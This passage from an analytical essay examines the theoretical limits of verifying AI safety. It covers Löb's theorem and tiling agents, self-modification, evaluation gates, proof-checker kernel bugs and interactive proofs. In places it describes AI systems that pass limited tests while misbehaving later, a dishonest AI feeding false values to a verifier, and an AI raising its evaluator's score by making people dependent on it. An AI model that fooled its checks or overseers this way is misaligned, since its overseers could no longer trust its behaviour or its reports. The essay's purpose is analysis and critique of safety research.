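Unlike Turing's checker, which had to answer, A may abstain. If A answered "halts", it would be wrong, so a safe A does not give that answer, and G halts. Anyone who accepts that A is safe can therefore prove that G halts, but A cannot give that answer, because giving it would make it false.

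This version fails if A sometimes runs forever, because G would then never receive a verdict. To handle this case and AIs that answer at random, Panigrahy and Sharan give G two inputs, a program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. G can always finish checking a written record. If the record is not genuine, or does not end with the verdict "halts", G stops. Otherwise, G runs P on the same two inputs and adds "Not" to the front of the output. This run also ends, because a safe A gives the verdict "halts" only for programs that halt, so G always halts.

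Suppose that A could approve G itself. Someone could then give G its own code and the genuine record of that run as inputs. G would run G on the same inputs, which would start another such run, and so on forever. A's approval would be false, so a safe A never gives it. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar theorems for planning (finding a series of moves that leads to a goal, or proving that there is none) and for deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. They also find a similar limit for systems that give probabilities, if "safe" means that about 70% of the programs given a 70% chance of halting do halt.

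### What the failure amounts to

The program G does not expose a weakness in A's reasoning. Suppose somebody asks Bob, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If Bob says "no", he is wrong, because he has just answered "no". If he says "yes", he is wrong too. He can avoid a false answer only by staying silent. Everyone else can then truthfully say that he did not answer "no", but that does not make them more intelligent than Bob.

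In the same way, a second AI that people trust could certify that G halts, although it would have its own version of G. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that humans have some insight that machines lack, because people can see that Gödel's sentences are true. A common objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans have such an insight, and they avoid the objection by assuming that A is safe and proving only what follows.

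Oddly, that assumption means that A can stop being an AGI without any change to its code. Suppose that A is safe but nobody has established this. People then cannot use the argument above to prove that G halts, so G does not count against A being an AGI. Once they accept that A is safe, they can prove that G halts, and A is no longer an AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan allow people to accept A's safety on the basis of experiments, in which case the human's proof is only as reliable as those experiments.

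The theorem assumes that people already accept that A is safe, and derives one thing that A cannot do. It does not show that people cannot establish A's safety, so it does not support the unverifiability claim.

Safety in this sense also has little to do with Friendliness. A system that never makes a false claim could give a poisoner accurate instructions, or kill everyone without making any claims. And a Friendly AI could honestly but wrongly say that it will not rain tomorrow, which would make it unsafe by this definition. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their definitions are strict and that real systems may rely on others. Their definition of safety is closest to soundness in a verifier. If A is a verifier, it loses little by meeting this definition. It may have to abstain when it checks software that uses A's verdicts, but an independent checker can then take over.

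### Finite machines of every size

In the June 2026 paper that applies Trakhtenbrot's theorem to AI, Gumbau Mezquita claimed a much broader conflict between safety and generality. The theorem's significance is clearer when compared with a more encouraging result from 1929. Gödel proved that any statement in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", has a proof if it holds in every possible structure, finite or infinite. A computer that lists all proofs will therefore eventually confirm any such statement.

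Trakhtenbrot showed that this fails if we consider only finite structures. Some statements hold in all finite structures but not in all structures. For example, every finite queue with anyone in it has a last person, but an endless queue has none. Gödel's theorem does not guarantee that a search for proofs will confirm such statements, and Trakhtenbrot proved that no other procedure can confirm them all either. However, if a safety claim fails on some finite machine, a computer that tries machines in order of size will eventually find the failure.

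Limiting the size of the machines removes the difficulty, because the number of cases is then finite. Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking even one fixed machine can be PSPACE-hard, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. He compares this to chess, which has about 10^44 positions. The imaginary supercomputer would need about three billion billion years to examine them all.

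His reply depends on the claim, which he does not prove, that general specifications of alignment need a logical language expressive enough to bring in these hard problems. Finding perfect play in chess is far harder than checking that a program makes only legal moves, and alignment may also have parts that are easier or harder to check. He also overstates the result. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems that no method can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). He concludes from this that some specifications take exponential time to check, but some rates of growth are faster than polynomial and slower than exponential.

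### Whether safety survives self-modification

The more original part of the paper is about AIs that change themselves. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a successor. He assumes that what the successor does depends only on what the program does, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He also assumes that a program that never answers anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. He then proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it matches its successor in safety, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. Whether a program matches its successor depends only on what the program computes, and some programs match while others do not, so Rice's theorem applies.

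This proof works, but his conclusion does not follow from it. He says that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even when the program is already known to be safe. But the theorem covers programs whose present safety is unknown, and the difficulty may come entirely from not knowing it, as it does in his own example. He counts a program as safe if it answers every input, and his rule produces a successor that answers at most the input 0. No successor is ever safe under this rule, so for programs known to be safe, an algorithm that always predicts an unsafe successor is always right.

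Under some rules of self-modification, though, no algorithm can predict, for every safe program, whether its successor will be safe. Suppose an AI contains a numbered list of routines and counts as safe if the first one is harmless. Each modification deletes the first routine and moves the others up. The second routine could be any program, so knowing that the first is harmless doesn't help predict whether the second is. Under other rules prediction is trivial, and the designers have some say in which rule their AI follows.

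Gumbau Mezquita also claims that algorithms can certify permanent safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general but narrow. The chess program that keeps revising its strategy but never changes its legality check is a counterexample to the first part, because the proof that its moves are legal covers every successor. He accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, but says that the AI would then lose some of its capacity to improve itself. The theorem does not establish how much it would lose, which is what matters to builders.

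The second part is true by definition, because he uses "general" for systems capable of unrestricted self-modification. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training would therefore be narrow, even if it could prove theorems, write software and translate forty languages. The conflict he describes is between certified safety and unrestricted self-modification, which an AI could lack and still be extremely capable. He says that his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a particular system ever goes wrong in the way he describes is an empirical question.

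Like Rice's theorem, these results do not rule out a proof about one particular design. András Kornai, who thinks that no physical safety mechanism can restrain an AGI, argues that people need deductive guarantees, not algorithmic ones.

### Limited inspection and delay

Gumbau Mezquita also considers verifiers that look at only finitely many of a system's responses. Suppose a verifier tests an AI on the first 1,000 inputs. An AI that behaves well on those and badly on all later ones will pass. If the verifier tests 1,001 inputs after the next modification, the modified AI can still pass and behave badly from input 1,002 onwards. The same can happen after every modification, so an AI could pass every test it faces without ever being safe.

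He then says that every verifier that finishes in finite time must be limited in this way. That is true of a verifier that judges only by responses, but one that reads the code can establish facts about infinitely many inputs at once, as the proof about the chess program does. His point is therefore a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it does not affect proofs. He also argues that adding more AIs as supervisors only moves the problem up a level. This assumes that each supervisor keeps modifying itself, although designers could leave a supervisor fixed.

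Even a perfect verifier takes time, and an AI that keeps working while the verifier checks its latest modification is running unverified. Pausing the AI after each modification until the check is complete would prevent this, but if the AI modified itself after every hour of work and each check took a day, it would work only 4% of the time.

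## Löb's theorem and trust in self-modified successors

An older and simpler objection than Gumbau Mezquita's recent theorem about self-modification is that a superintelligence could rewrite its own program and remove whatever its makers put there, so verifying the version they switch on seems pointless. In *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, Kaj Sotala replies that being able to do something doesn't mean wanting to do it. He could drive a knife through his own heart, but he doesn't. Parents did not choose to love their children, but they don't want to get rid of that love when they learn where it came from. In a similar example from his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that would make him enjoy murder, because he judges it by his present values. An AI would likewise judge a change to its goals by its present goals, and it would usually achieve less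 of what it wants now if it stopped wanting it.

This is a good answer to the idea that a Friendly AI would abandon its goals out of resentment, but it does not show that the goals will always survive. If a blackmailer who can read the AI's code threatens to kill a million people unless the AI deletes its concern for humans, that concern gives it a reason to comply. An AI may also damage its goals by accident while trying to make itself faster. And an AI with bad goals has the same reason to keep them as a Friendly one, which makes it more important to verify the first version.

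### Small risks over many changes

Accidents are Yudkowsky's main reason for wanting proofs. Suppose that each of *n* modifications has an independent chance *p* of distorting the AI's goals, and that nothing ever repairs the damage. The goals then survive all the changes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For a billion modifications, this gives:

| Chance of distortion per change | Chance that the goals survive |
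|---|---|
| One in a million | About 1 in 10^434 |
| One in a billion | 37% |
| One in a hundred billion | 99% |

Testing alone could hardly establish the figure in the last row. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure per change is below one in a hundred billion, someone would have to observe about 300 billion changes with no failures.

In his June 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky concludes that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes to the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals. If the AI proves each change correct and its axioms are true, the billionth change is as safe as the first. The axioms might be false, but the AI runs that risk once instead of a billion times. Yudkowsky proposes such proofs only for certain kinds of change, at certain stages of development, and inside a computer chip. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*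 (2014) objects that a proof about the environment has to start from arbitrary assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This criticism is fair for proofs about the outside world but weaker for proofs about the AI's own reasoning, where the main assumption is that the chip works.

The formula's assumptions that failures are independent and never repaired are also open to question. Correlation between failures makes redundancy less effective, but here it lowers the total risk. If every change relies on one method that either always works or always fails, the total risk is just the chance that the method is bad. Proof is such a method, and a simple engineering rule, such as never editing the file that holds the goals, might be another. If an unmodified copy of the AI also reviews every change and repairs 999 of every 1,000 distortions, a risk of one in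 a million per change falls to one in a billion, and the chance of survival rises from practically nothing to 37%.

The least secure assumption is that *p* stays the same. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests each proposed change on fresh data and makes every test stricter than the last. For example, to limit the chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement to 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly approving a change, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42%, and the *k*th 5% divided by *k*(*k* + 1). These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, and the total risk cannot exceed their sum, even if the errors are not independent.

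The extra strictness requires surprisingly few additional examples. By their formula, about 236,000 examples are enough for the first test to detect an improvement of one percentage point nine times out of ten, and about 1.3 million are enough for the billionth. Without such a limit, errors soon mount up. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, Wu and colleagues adopted every change to a numerical program that did better on a sample of eight problems. In 76.5% of the runs, they adopted at least one useless or harmful change.

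So relying on tests does not necessarily make an AI's errors accumulate. But these tests measure an average score on one kind of task, and a change could raise that average while causing a disaster once in a trillion uses. Yudkowsky's doubts about testing changes to an AI's goals therefore still apply. The guarantee also requires that no change can alter the tests, the data or the record of how much risk remains, so it does not cover an AI that can rewrite everything.

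Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, finds that some statistical checks must reject almost all safe changes in order to block almost all unsafe ones. Suppose a checker gives each proposed change a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes form overlapping bell curves one standard deviation apart. If the checker may approve only one in a million unsafe changes, it has to set the passing score so high that only about 87 in a million safe changes pass. A sound verifier avoids this trade-off because it never approves an unsafe change, and in Scrivens's comparison one such verifier approves about half of the safe changes.

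However, the figure of 87 depends on how much the curves overlap. With 25 times as much independent evidence about each change, the curves would be five standard deviations apart, and the checker could approve about 60% of the safe changes at the same risk. Wu and colleagues can keep approving improvements because they collect more evidence as their standard rises.

Scrivens's own verifier approves only small changes. Suppose a robot's path stays two metres from an obstacle, and changing its settings by one unit moves the path by at most four metres. Any change of less than half a unit is then safe. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the verifier approved about 35% of the safe changes, but its safety guarantee relied on an estimate of how much changes affect the model's behaviour.

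### What an agent cannot prove about its successor

Supporters of requiring an AI to prove something about each change before making it discovered that this requirement creates its own difficulty. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber had described such an AI, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Yudkowsky's 2013 post announced a paper in which he and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents with the same goals. They called these "tiling" agents because the design repeats like a tile across a floor.

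Suppose that agent A takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. A is thinking of building B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs much faster. A cannot check all of B's future actions in advance, because if A could work them out, it would hardly need B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that A's trust not depend on predicting what B will do, which they call the Vingean principle. A has to reason in general terms:

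1. B takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action that B takes is safe.

A can establish step 1 by reading B's code. A cannot prove step 2 from T, although the step seems obvious because A relies on T in all its own decisions. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves S. A can therefore establish step 2 only for actions that T already proves safe. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

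Löb's proof starts from the assumption that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then S". Gödel's method of coding statements as numbers lets L refer to itself.

1. Suppose that T proves L. A proof is a finite list of steps that anyone can check mechanically, so T also proves "T proves L". Together with L, this gives a proof of S.
2. The reasoning in step 1 is simple enough to carry out inside T. T therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
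3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then S". That sentence is L, so T proves L.
4. By step 1, T proves S.

If T could prove step 2 of A's argument for every statement S, it would also prove "0 = 1". A version of the theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory, so the obstacle affects them as well as ideal agents.

The theorem does not show that B is unsafe or that people cannot verify it. People who believe that T's axioms are true can add that belief as a premise. Step 2 then follows, and so does the safety of every later successor that keeps the rule. The theorem only prevents A from reaching the same conclusion from T alone.

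The builders could therefore decide in advance to let A build any successor that acts only on proofs from T and imposes the same restrictions on its own successors. A could check this by inspecting the code, without having to prove that T is reliable. The whole line of successors would be as safe as T, but no member could adopt better axioms or replace proof with a better way of reasoning. Each would also follow a rule it could not justify by its own standards.

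Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes another restriction, under which B can think but not act. B looks for proofs and gives them to A, which checks them and takes the actions. A then has a proof for each action and does not need to trust B in general. B's speed is still useful, but every proof and action has to go through A.

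### Successors with weaker theories

A can also approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. T1 consists of T0 and the premise that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same premise about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T5 can prove that the conclusions of an agent that uses T4 are true, so it can build one. That agent can build one that uses T3, and the sequence can continue only until an agent uses T0.

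The loss may matter less than it seems. The builders could start the AI at level one billion, which takes only a few more symbols to write down than level five, and the AI could make a billion changes. With each change, it would lose one premise about the reliability of a theory, which ordinary engineering would hardly ever need. But an AI that reached T0 could not approve any further change, even one that fixed a fault.

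Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can justify building the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. At least one of these constructions has a defect called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is to press a button at some time, with no deadline. The first agent proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. Every later agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button.

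Prohibitions are again safer than duties. A consistent theory that covers arithmetic never wrongly proves that a program will keep a safe closed, because if the program did open the safe, the theory could also prove that by following the run step by step, and would contradict itself. But such a theory can wrongly prove that somebody will eventually press a button. An endless line of agents could therefore be reliable about avoiding harm but not about helping people.

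Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI looked for ways to avoid the procrastination paradox without running into Löb's theorem again, and found partial solutions. Their review of such work, *Vingean Reflection* (announced in MIRI's *New report*, 2015), concedes that real AIs are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs.

A more radical option is to change the logic. Löb's theorem depends on a few basic rules, such as the rule that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves in this way, and offers two that remain consistent. A logic that can express self-referential sentences can escape the theorem only by giving up at least one of those rules, which limits how its agents can reason about their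 own knowledge.

### Trust without certainty

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on this to prove tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In their simplest theorem, the agent chooses one plan for every possible situation. If the results depend only on its outward behaviour, it gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it could have included the new behaviour in the plan. The blackmailer breaks that condition by caring what the code contains. Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so there is no later decision for it to trust.

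They also consider an agent that chooses each response separately, which can have a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, although it would do better as an agent that always presses green.

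Their theorem for this agent assumes there are no such traps and covers only modifications that change one response to one situation. It also requires the agent to estimate how good its best action will be as accurately as if it already knew the action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Even then, the theorem shows only that the agent will not strictly prefer to modify itself, so it might still be indifferent. The theorem also applies equally to agents with terrible goals. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and think that tiling theorems are still a long way from yielding significant practical advice.

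Part of the difficulty is that ordinary probability theory assumes an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. An agent with a smarter successor does not, since the successor may just finish a calculation that the agent could have done itself with more time. Soares and Fallenstein included this logical uncertainty in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues published logical induction, a method for handling it.

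A logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. If it gives a mathematical statement a probability of 0.7, traders can pay 70 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the statement is true. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose every statement in some long series is true, but the inductor keeps pricing new ones at 50 cents. A trader that detected the pattern could keep buying and profit without limit, so the price has to rise towards a dollar, even if nobody has yet proved the later statements.

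The inductor also comes to trust its future opinions. If it regularly priced statements at 50 cents while expecting to price them at 90 cents the next day, a trader could profit by buying today and selling tomorrow. A logical inductor can therefore rely on its later opinions before it knows the reasons for them, whereas Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from doing so.

Logical induction gives up certainty. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no general limit on how long that takes, and Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. That is a serious weakness if one early mistake could be fatal. The method is also far too slow for practical use. It concerns beliefs, not actions, and an earlier attempt to combine it with a decision theory did not produce a tiling theorem.

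*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be enough for people who must decide whether to let an AI modify itself, as long as they can check it again before the period ends.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post argued that there were so many possible models of AI that work on one of them had only a tiny chance of being relevant, and that a paper on keeping the Chinese economy growing might be just as useful. Yudkowsky replied that he would also be interested in a paper on how one economy could build another while keeping its basic prices fixed. He thought a first formal model was worth having because it lets researchers state exactly what they cannot yet do. In the post itself, he had argued that someone who cannot explain how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power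 is too confused about chess to build a practical chess program. The commenter's doubt about the model was reasonable, because the leading AI systems of 2026 do not decide what to do by proving theorems about their actions. But developers still have to decide when to rely on a successor whose reasoning they cannot follow, and the work on tiling at least shows which simple answers fail.

### Goertzel's fixed architecture

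In March 2010 Goertzel suggested avoiding the problem by keeping a few parts of the AI permanently fixed. In his design, GOLEM, a goal evaluator outside the rest of the system scores possible future worlds. A searcher looks for new programs to run the AI, and a predictor estimates which worlds each program would lead to. A fixed metaprogram then installs the program with the best expected score. For instance, a program with a 90% chance of a world worth 10 points and a 10% chance of one worth −100 has an expected score of −1, so the metaprogram would instead install a program certain to produce a world worth 2.

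The system can also replace its searcher and predictor with better ones. A fixed tester judges each new predictor by how well it would have predicted the past. One of the AI's goals is to preserve this overall structure. Goertzel conjectured that the AI would provably keep the structure while pursuing its goals, as long as the evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He sketched some proofs but called the theorems "pretty weak".

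Löb's theorem is less of an obstacle here because the metaprogram only compares scores and does not have to prove that a new program reasons correctly. People can verify the fixed parts from outside. The drawback is that the AI cannot improve those parts.

Mike Tintner objected on a mailing list that an AI unable to overturn its goals would not be generally intelligent, since people can convert from religion to atheism or from selfishness to altruism. Goertzel replied with an imaginary man whose only ultimate goal is to do what an alien god on a mountain wants. If the god asks for new science, works of art and cures for suffering, the man can be extremely creative without ever changing that goal. This is a good reply, but it makes the god entirely responsible for what the man does.

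Goertzel admits that the evaluator is the difficult part. It would have to be a huge simulation engine, and he at first hoped that a narrow AI, without goals of its own, could serve as one. Demski questioned this, because the evaluator would also need to improve. If a second general AI improved it, that AI would need an evaluator too. Their solution was to let the searcher find faster programs that give approximately the same scores as the original evaluator. But a search for high-scoring programs will also tend to find programs that the faster evaluator scores too highly, so someone has to keep comparing its scores with the original's.

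Even an evaluator that measures exactly what it should can mislead if it measures too little. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a series of updates that a gate, an automatic check on proposed changes, accepts one after another while the AI gets steadily worse. The gate gives an AI ten tasks and counts how many it solves within a time limit. At first the AI solves all ten, but too slowly to score. Each update makes it solve one more task quickly and lose the ability to solve another:

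| Updates accepted | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly | Solved in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the number of tasks the AI can solve falls from 10 to 5, even though nobody is attempting deception. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. GOLEM's evaluator would similarly miss any harm that appeared only after its simulations ended.

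They also prove that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. As in Turing's proof, for any gate there is a program that does well if the gate rejects it and badly if the gate accepts it. A gate that requires proofs never accepts a bad update, but it rejects infinitely many good ones. Making the gate's decisions random does not remove the limit, and hiding its code only makes such a program harder to find. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

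An evaluator that stays the same can also become unreliable as the system it judges changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, describes a saved verifier that was wrong about 91% of the later runs it passed. The review recommends that no changeable part of a system both propose and judge a change.

Goertzel thought the goals themselves would need updating as the world changed, in a way that kept their original spirit, and he considered this harder than preserving a fixed goal. He suggested basing the evaluator on coherent aggregated volition, his method for combining people's actual goals and beliefs, and repeating the calculation as people changed. But the AI would itself help to change people, so it could get a better score by making them more dependent on it, even if the evaluator worked as designed. Goertzel expected that such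 a system would eventually depart from the original human goals and develop in a new direction that nobody could predict.

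## Yampolskiy's argument that every verifier needs a verifier

Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from proving its own reliability. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) raises a wider problem that affects people as well as programs. Anyone who checks a proof can make a mistake, so someone else should check the checker, another person should check them, and so on until nobody is left to check the last one. In 2020 Yampolskiy made unverifiability part of his case that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

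### How the regress works

Yampolskiy uses "verifier" for any agent that can check a proof step by step, from the axioms to the conclusion. A verifier may be a mathematician, the mathematical community, a computer program, or a person working with a program. A proof deserves only as much trust as the verifier that approved it, and a different verifier might have rejected it.

One suggested way to stop the regress is a verifier that checks itself, but an error might make it wrongly report that it is correct. People could also accept some verifier without proof, as they accept an axiom, but that wouldn't show that the verifier is correct. In practice the chain usually ends with one person, whose mind nobody can inspect. Yampolskiy concludes that the probability that a proof is correct can approach 100% but never reach it.

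Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of published mathematics papers contain errors. Suppose that a proof starts with a one in three chance of being wrong, that each reviewer misses a mistake one time in ten, and that no reviewer rejects a correct proof. If the reviewers' lapses are independent, the chance that the proof is wrong falls to about 1 in 2,000 after three approvals and 1 in two million after six. But if all the reviewers miss the same 1% of mistakes, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same faulty textbook, the chance never falls below about 1 in 200, however many of them approve. Yampolskiy is a little too optimistic, because more checking brings people closer to certainty only if the new checkers can fail in different ways from the old ones.

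Yampolskiy infers that nobody can verify AI, because an AI can act as a verifier and nobody can verify verifiers. If "verify" means "make certain", this is true, but it is equally true of a pocket calculator, which is a verifier because it can check sums. He also suggests that capability and control trade off like the position and momentum of a particle, where fixing one more precisely makes the other less certain. He supports this only with the analogy, whereas physicists can derive their trade-off from quantum mechanics.

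### Proofs that nobody can read

A human at the end of the chain is little help if the proof is too long or complex for humans to check. The classic case is the four-colour theorem. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. They supposed that some maps needed five colours, took the smallest such map, and showed that it would have to contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of regions. A computer check then showed, for each arrangement, that any such map containing it could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five colours. This contradicted the assumption that they had started with the smallest, so no map needs five colours. With well over a thousand arrangements on the list, nobody could realistically repeat the computer's work by hand.

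The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was not a proof in the traditional sense, because mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check it. He thought the computer's part was more like an experiment. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Nobody rejects a proof because students find it too hard, so it would be odd to reject one because professionals do. Teller's reply is convincing about the truth of the theorem, but Tymoczko identified a real risk, since people are less likely to notice an error in a proof they can't read.

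Advanced AI could make such proofs common. Yampolskiy mentions a 200-terabyte computer proof from 2016, and he distinguishes proofs that are too long to survey from proofs that are too complex to comprehend. Formal proof deals with both in the same way, because whoever finds the proof, even a superintelligence, has to write it as a series of steps that each apply one of a few fixed rules. A person or a simple program can check any step without knowing why the prover took it. But people who don't understand the proof may not notice that the theorem is not the one they wanted.

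### Small checkers for long proofs

Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, separates finding a proof from checking it. Other parts of the software may help build the proof, but a relatively small program called the kernel has to approve it. People can examine the kernel once and then use it on proofs of any length. All the steps then share one risk, that the kernel is faulty, which is why Yudkowsky could regard ten thousand steps as no less reliable than ten. This also answers the mathematician Philip Davis, whom Yampolskiy quotes. Davis argued in 1972 that longer proofs are less likely to be right, and that all really deep theorems are therefore false or at best unproved.

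Lean's kernel did turn out to be faulty. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently.

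Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains how this happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. The copy of nanoda was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug that let through what the disproof had put in that part. Three days after Kumar's post, another user reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the same trick could have produced a "proof" that any AI is Friendly.

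Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. He would rather make kernels smaller by building complicated kinds of definition from a few axioms instead of adding rules for them. Two days later, however, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

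Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, responded to the bugs by supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI, as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche never accepts a false theorem. De Moura (2026) makes clear in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this does not end the regress. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the old checker could in principle have hidden a bug in the new one. The proof also assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and Gödel's result about consistency makes some such assumption unavoidable. The software that turns con-leche into a running program might also contain errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same method.

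Each of these measures leaves some doubt, but an undetected error would require increasingly unlikely coincidences. For instance, two separate sets of programming tools would probably have to go wrong in the same way for con-leche and its translation to accept the same false theorem.

### Weak verifiers and strong provers

Interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover, offer another reply to Yampolskiy. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) illustrates them with an example from a textbook by Arora and Barak. A woman who cannot tell red from green holds two wallets, and a man tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to switch them, and asks him which is which. If the wallets are the same colour, he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. His chance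 of guessing correctly in every round is about one in a thousand over ten rounds and one in a million over twenty. If he keeps answering correctly, she can become almost certain that the wallets differ, even though she cannot see the difference. Intelligence does not help him bluff as long as he cannot see or predict the switches.

Carlson objects that Yampolskiy mentions the limited accuracy of probabilistic proofs but leaves out that the verifier can make the chance of error as small as she likes, such as 1 in 2^100. In a similar method for very long proofs, the prover rewrites the proof in a form that spreads any mistake widely, so the verifier can probably detect it by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits.

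Carlson proposes using such methods to check AIs, and to let each generation of AI check a more powerful successor. The most convincing application is detecting tampering. Suppose people approve an AI's ethics module, keep a copy, and later want to know whether the AI's current module still does the same thing. If both modules belong to a certain class of very simple programs, the verifier can turn each into a polynomial and compare their values at random points. If the range of points is large enough, two modules that behave differently will agree at no more than a third of them. After 20 comparisons, the chance of missing such a difference is less than one in three billion.

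In Carlson's version, the AI computes the values. A dishonest AI could report matching numbers, so the verifier should compute the values herself. She also needs to know that the module she is given is the one the AI runs.

To check behaviour more generally, Carlson gives each basic rule in the AI's control system a prime number and multiplies the numbers of the rules that a behaviour uses. In one example, 31 stands for asking whether a task is ethical, and a behaviour that includes this question gets the number 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. Anyone can check whether the AI asked by seeing if the number is divisible by 31. But multiplication ignores order, so a surgical robot that asks permission before operating gets the same number as one that asks afterwards, though the difference would matter to the patient. Carlson acknowledges that the order is lost but considers it irrelevant to the arithmetical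 test.

Carlson also suggests testing behaviours at random, but random tests can easily miss rare misbehaviour. A man who bluffs about the wallets fails half the rounds, whereas an AI that misbehaves in one situation in a billion would pass a million random tests 99.9% of the time. An interactive proof needs questions that are likely to expose any lie, and Carlson does not supply such questions for Friendliness. Carlson concedes that nobody can yet describe ethics precisely enough in general, and calls the methods necessary but not sufficient for human safety.

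### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the primes are distributed. The hypothesis is that wherever the function equals zero, apart from the well-understood cases −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found largely by Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that the release contained only Lean code, with no paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, and a person who spent ten seconds on each line would need 16 years of eight-hour days to read it.

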